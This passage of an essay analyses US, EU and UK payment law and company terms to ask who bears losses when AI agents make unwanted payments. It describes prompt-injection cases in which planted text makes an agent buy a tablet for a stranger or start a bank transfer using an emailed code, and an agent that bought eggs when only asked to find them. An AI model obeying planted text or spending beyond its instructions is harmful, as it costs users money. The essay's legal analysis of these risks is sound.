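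**Furnishing** is probably the most difficult part. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, if a customer gives a card to a relative who then spends more than the customer allowed, the customer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank that the relative's transfers are no longer authorised. A bank could argue that a customer who logs an agent in to an account has given access to its developer in the same way.

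The same interpretation treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. In 2021 guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, took the same view of transfers made by a fraudster who tricks a customer into revealing account details. This helps a customer if an attacker steals and uses a password, but it helps less if the attacker only steers the agent, because the attacker may never obtain the password.

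Where the agent runs may again matter. If it runs in the user's own browser and the developer never receives the card details, the user can argue that they furnished nothing to anyone. That argument is weaker if the user has signed in to the bank on the developer's servers. No court or regulator appears to have decided how the exception applies to a browser agent.

Customers who report an unauthorized transfer within two business days of learning that a card or other access device is lost or stolen usually lose at most $50. The limit can rise to $500 after that, and customers who wait more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement may lose everything taken after the 60 days. These deadlines suit a stolen card better than a hijacked agent, because the customer still has the card or device when an agent is hijacked.

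The bank also has to prove that the transfer was authorised. It can't raise the limits on the customer's liability because the customer was careless, for example by giving the agent a vague request or ignoring a warning. But it could still argue that the customer gave the agent access.

### Credit cards in the United States

The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50. Under its definition, which is narrower than Regulation E's in one respect, a charge is unauthorized only if the person who made it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit.

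A person has apparent authority to use a card when the cardholder's conduct leads the shop to reasonably believe that the person is allowed to use it. In a 1991 case, Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems, a company gave a fuel card to a pilot, who used it for flights the company had not agreed to pay for. The federal appeals court in New York held the company liable because it had voluntarily given him the card. A card issuer could make the same argument against a customer who logs an agent in to a shopping account with a saved card.

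The comparison is imperfect because the company had chosen the pilot, while the customer never chose the person who wrote the planted text. A court might also ask whether Amazon could reasonably believe that its customer wanted an expensive tablet sent to an address added moments earlier. No court appears to have applied the pilot's case to an AI agent.

Credit cards also protect purchases that the customer did authorise. A customer can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, normally by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows it, and can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. In Guardio's test, Comet bought a watch from a fake Walmart shop. A customer in that position would have a strong claim without proving anything about the agent. But this protection doesn't cover a purchase from a genuine shop that delivered what the agent ordered.

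### Consent in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised "only if the payer has given consent" to it, in the form agreed between the payer and the bank. If the payer didn't consent, Article 73 requires the bank to refund the money by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the payer and reports them. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 follow the same structure.

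Under Article 72, a bank's record that someone used the customer's card or password correctly is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented. This matters for hijacked agents because their clicks look like the user's own.

Most electronic payments also need strong customer authentication. The bank must check independent factors from at least two of three groups: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, so an agent that obtains approval to pay a grocer €60 can't use it to pay someone else.

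The rule doesn't tie the approval to the goods or the delivery address, so a hijacked agent could still use it to buy an unwanted €60 tablet from the same grocer. Some payments, including many online ones under €30, are exempt, so an agent may be able to make small purchases without the customer approving each one.

If someone makes an unauthorised payment with a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other payment instrument, the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK. Customers who were grossly negligent with their security details bear the whole loss. A bank might call it gross negligence to leave a mailbox full of login codes open to an agent, but gross negligence is a high standard, and large companies now sell agents for this use. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

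European consumers have another protection that matters more for ordinary mistakes. They can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and the UK has a similar rule. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the customer can send them back without proving whose fault it was, though they may have to pay for the return. The right does not cover goods that spoil quickly, such as eggs or a hot meal.

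### Three losses under these rules

Suppose planted text makes one user's agent buy a $300 tablet and send it to a stranger, as in Zenity's attack on Atlas. A second user asks an agent only to find cheap eggs, but it buys them for $31.43, as Operator did for Geoffrey Fowler. A third user asks for a summary of recent emails, but planted text makes the agent open the user's bank's website, start a $2,000 transfer to the attacker and enter the code the bank emails.

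| Loss | US debit card or bank transfer | US credit card | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked purchase | Probably unauthorized, unless the user furnished access | Depends on apparent authority | Probably a refund if the user did not approve the payment |
| Misjudged purchase | Probably the user's loss | Probably the user's loss | Often returnable, but not if the goods spoil quickly |
| Transfer with an emailed code | Strong claim if the attacker used the code, less certain if the agent did | Does not apply | Depends on consent, authentication and gross negligence |

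These are inferences from the general rules. The tablet is the clearest case for a refund, because the user never wanted to buy anything. They would still have to convince the bank that the order was not theirs, and they might need the agent's log or a signed mandate to do so.

Fowler would find it much harder to recover his money through payment law, because he received the eggs. He might have a better argument in contract law. A US statute of 2000 on electronic signatures recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Fowler could say that an agent he had told only to "find" eggs could not bind him to buy them. The shop would reply that it had no way of knowing what he had told the agent. It's unclear who would win, and $31 is probably too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

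Under the wording of Regulation E, the refund for the bank transfer may depend on who entered the code, which would be strange because the user loses $2,000 either way. If the attacker received the code and used it from their own computer, as Zenity's researchers did with Slack, the transfer looks like ordinary account theft, because a person without authority obtained an access code by deception. If the hijacked agent entered the code in the user's session, the bank could argue that the user had given the agent access to both the account and the mailbox.

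In Europe the user could also argue that a code sent to an open mailbox does not count as strong authentication, so the bank must bear the loss. The bank would point to any other checks it had made.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. Here the fraudster deceived the agent and the user knew nothing about it, so the user would do better to argue that the payment was unauthorised. To deny both claims, a bank would have to say that the user consented to the payment but was not deceived into it. That position is hard to defend, but this gap between the two protections also appears untested.

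### What the companies' terms provide

Companies' terms mostly place responsibility on users, as Upwork's trial terms did. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A user who had paid $20 a month could therefore claim at most $240, which would not cover the $300 tablet, and would first have to show that OpenAI was liable.

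Such terms apply between the user and the company. They can't remove a user's right to a refund from the bank under Regulation E or the European rules, and consumer law in many countries restricts how far a company can exclude its liability. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't protect developers from users' claims either, since it dealt only with access to Amazon. A user might argue that a developer was negligent if the developer knew about a specific attack and could have blocked it with a coded limit. Anthropic closed Zenity's reports without announcing a specific fix, and a victim of a similar attack would probably cite that. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

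### Who should bear the loss

The best argument for leaving the loss with the user is that only the user knows what they wanted. If every regretted purchase led to a refund, some people would keep the goods and blame the agent. Users also decide which accounts to open to the agent, and someone who tells it to "take whatever action is needed" has accepted some risk. These points are strongest for mistakes within the user's instructions, such as booking a dull restaurant. They are weak when planted text hijacks the agent, because the user can't see the text and has no reliable way to compare how well different agents resist it.

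The developer can do most to prevent hijacks because it chooses the model, writes the harness, has the logs and can correct a weakness for every user at once. If one user in 10,000 lost $300 a year, refunds would cost the developer 3 cents per user, which it could easily add to the price. But hijacks may not be spread so evenly. A single planted text that reached 100,000 users in a week could cost $30 million, so a small developer would need to buy insurance or limit what its agent could buy. Many users might be better off with those limits.

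Developers can fairly object to paying for other companies' failures. Amazon's own assistant, for example, ordered the tablet, and Amazon was best placed to delay the order. Card networks' rules already make online shops bear many fraudulent charges when nobody has authenticated the buyer, so making shops bear more of the loss would not be a radical change. But shops often can't recognise an agent, and small shops can't investigate every order. Shops that must pay for agents' errors also have a much better reason to block agents. If courts require Amazon to admit agents it objects to, making Amazon pay for what those agents do will be harder to justify.

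Banks can refund customers quickly, as they already do for other kinds of fraud, and can spread the cost over millions of accounts. But a bank sees only the amount and the payee, so it can't tell a tablet ordered by a hijacked agent from one the customer wanted as a birthday present. If banks bore every loss, developers would have little financial reason to prevent hijacks, even though they are best able to do so.

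A reasonable compromise would be for the bank to refund the user first and then recover the money from the company whose failure caused the loss. The developer would pay when its agent followed instructions planted by an attacker, and the shop would contribute if it had ignored an obvious warning, such as an expensive order to a new address. Users would pay for purchases that they had approved or that fit a reasonable reading of their request. This would work only if developers had to keep the agent's logs and share the relevant part in a dispute. Because those logs may contain private emails, the bank should receive only the steps that led to the payment.
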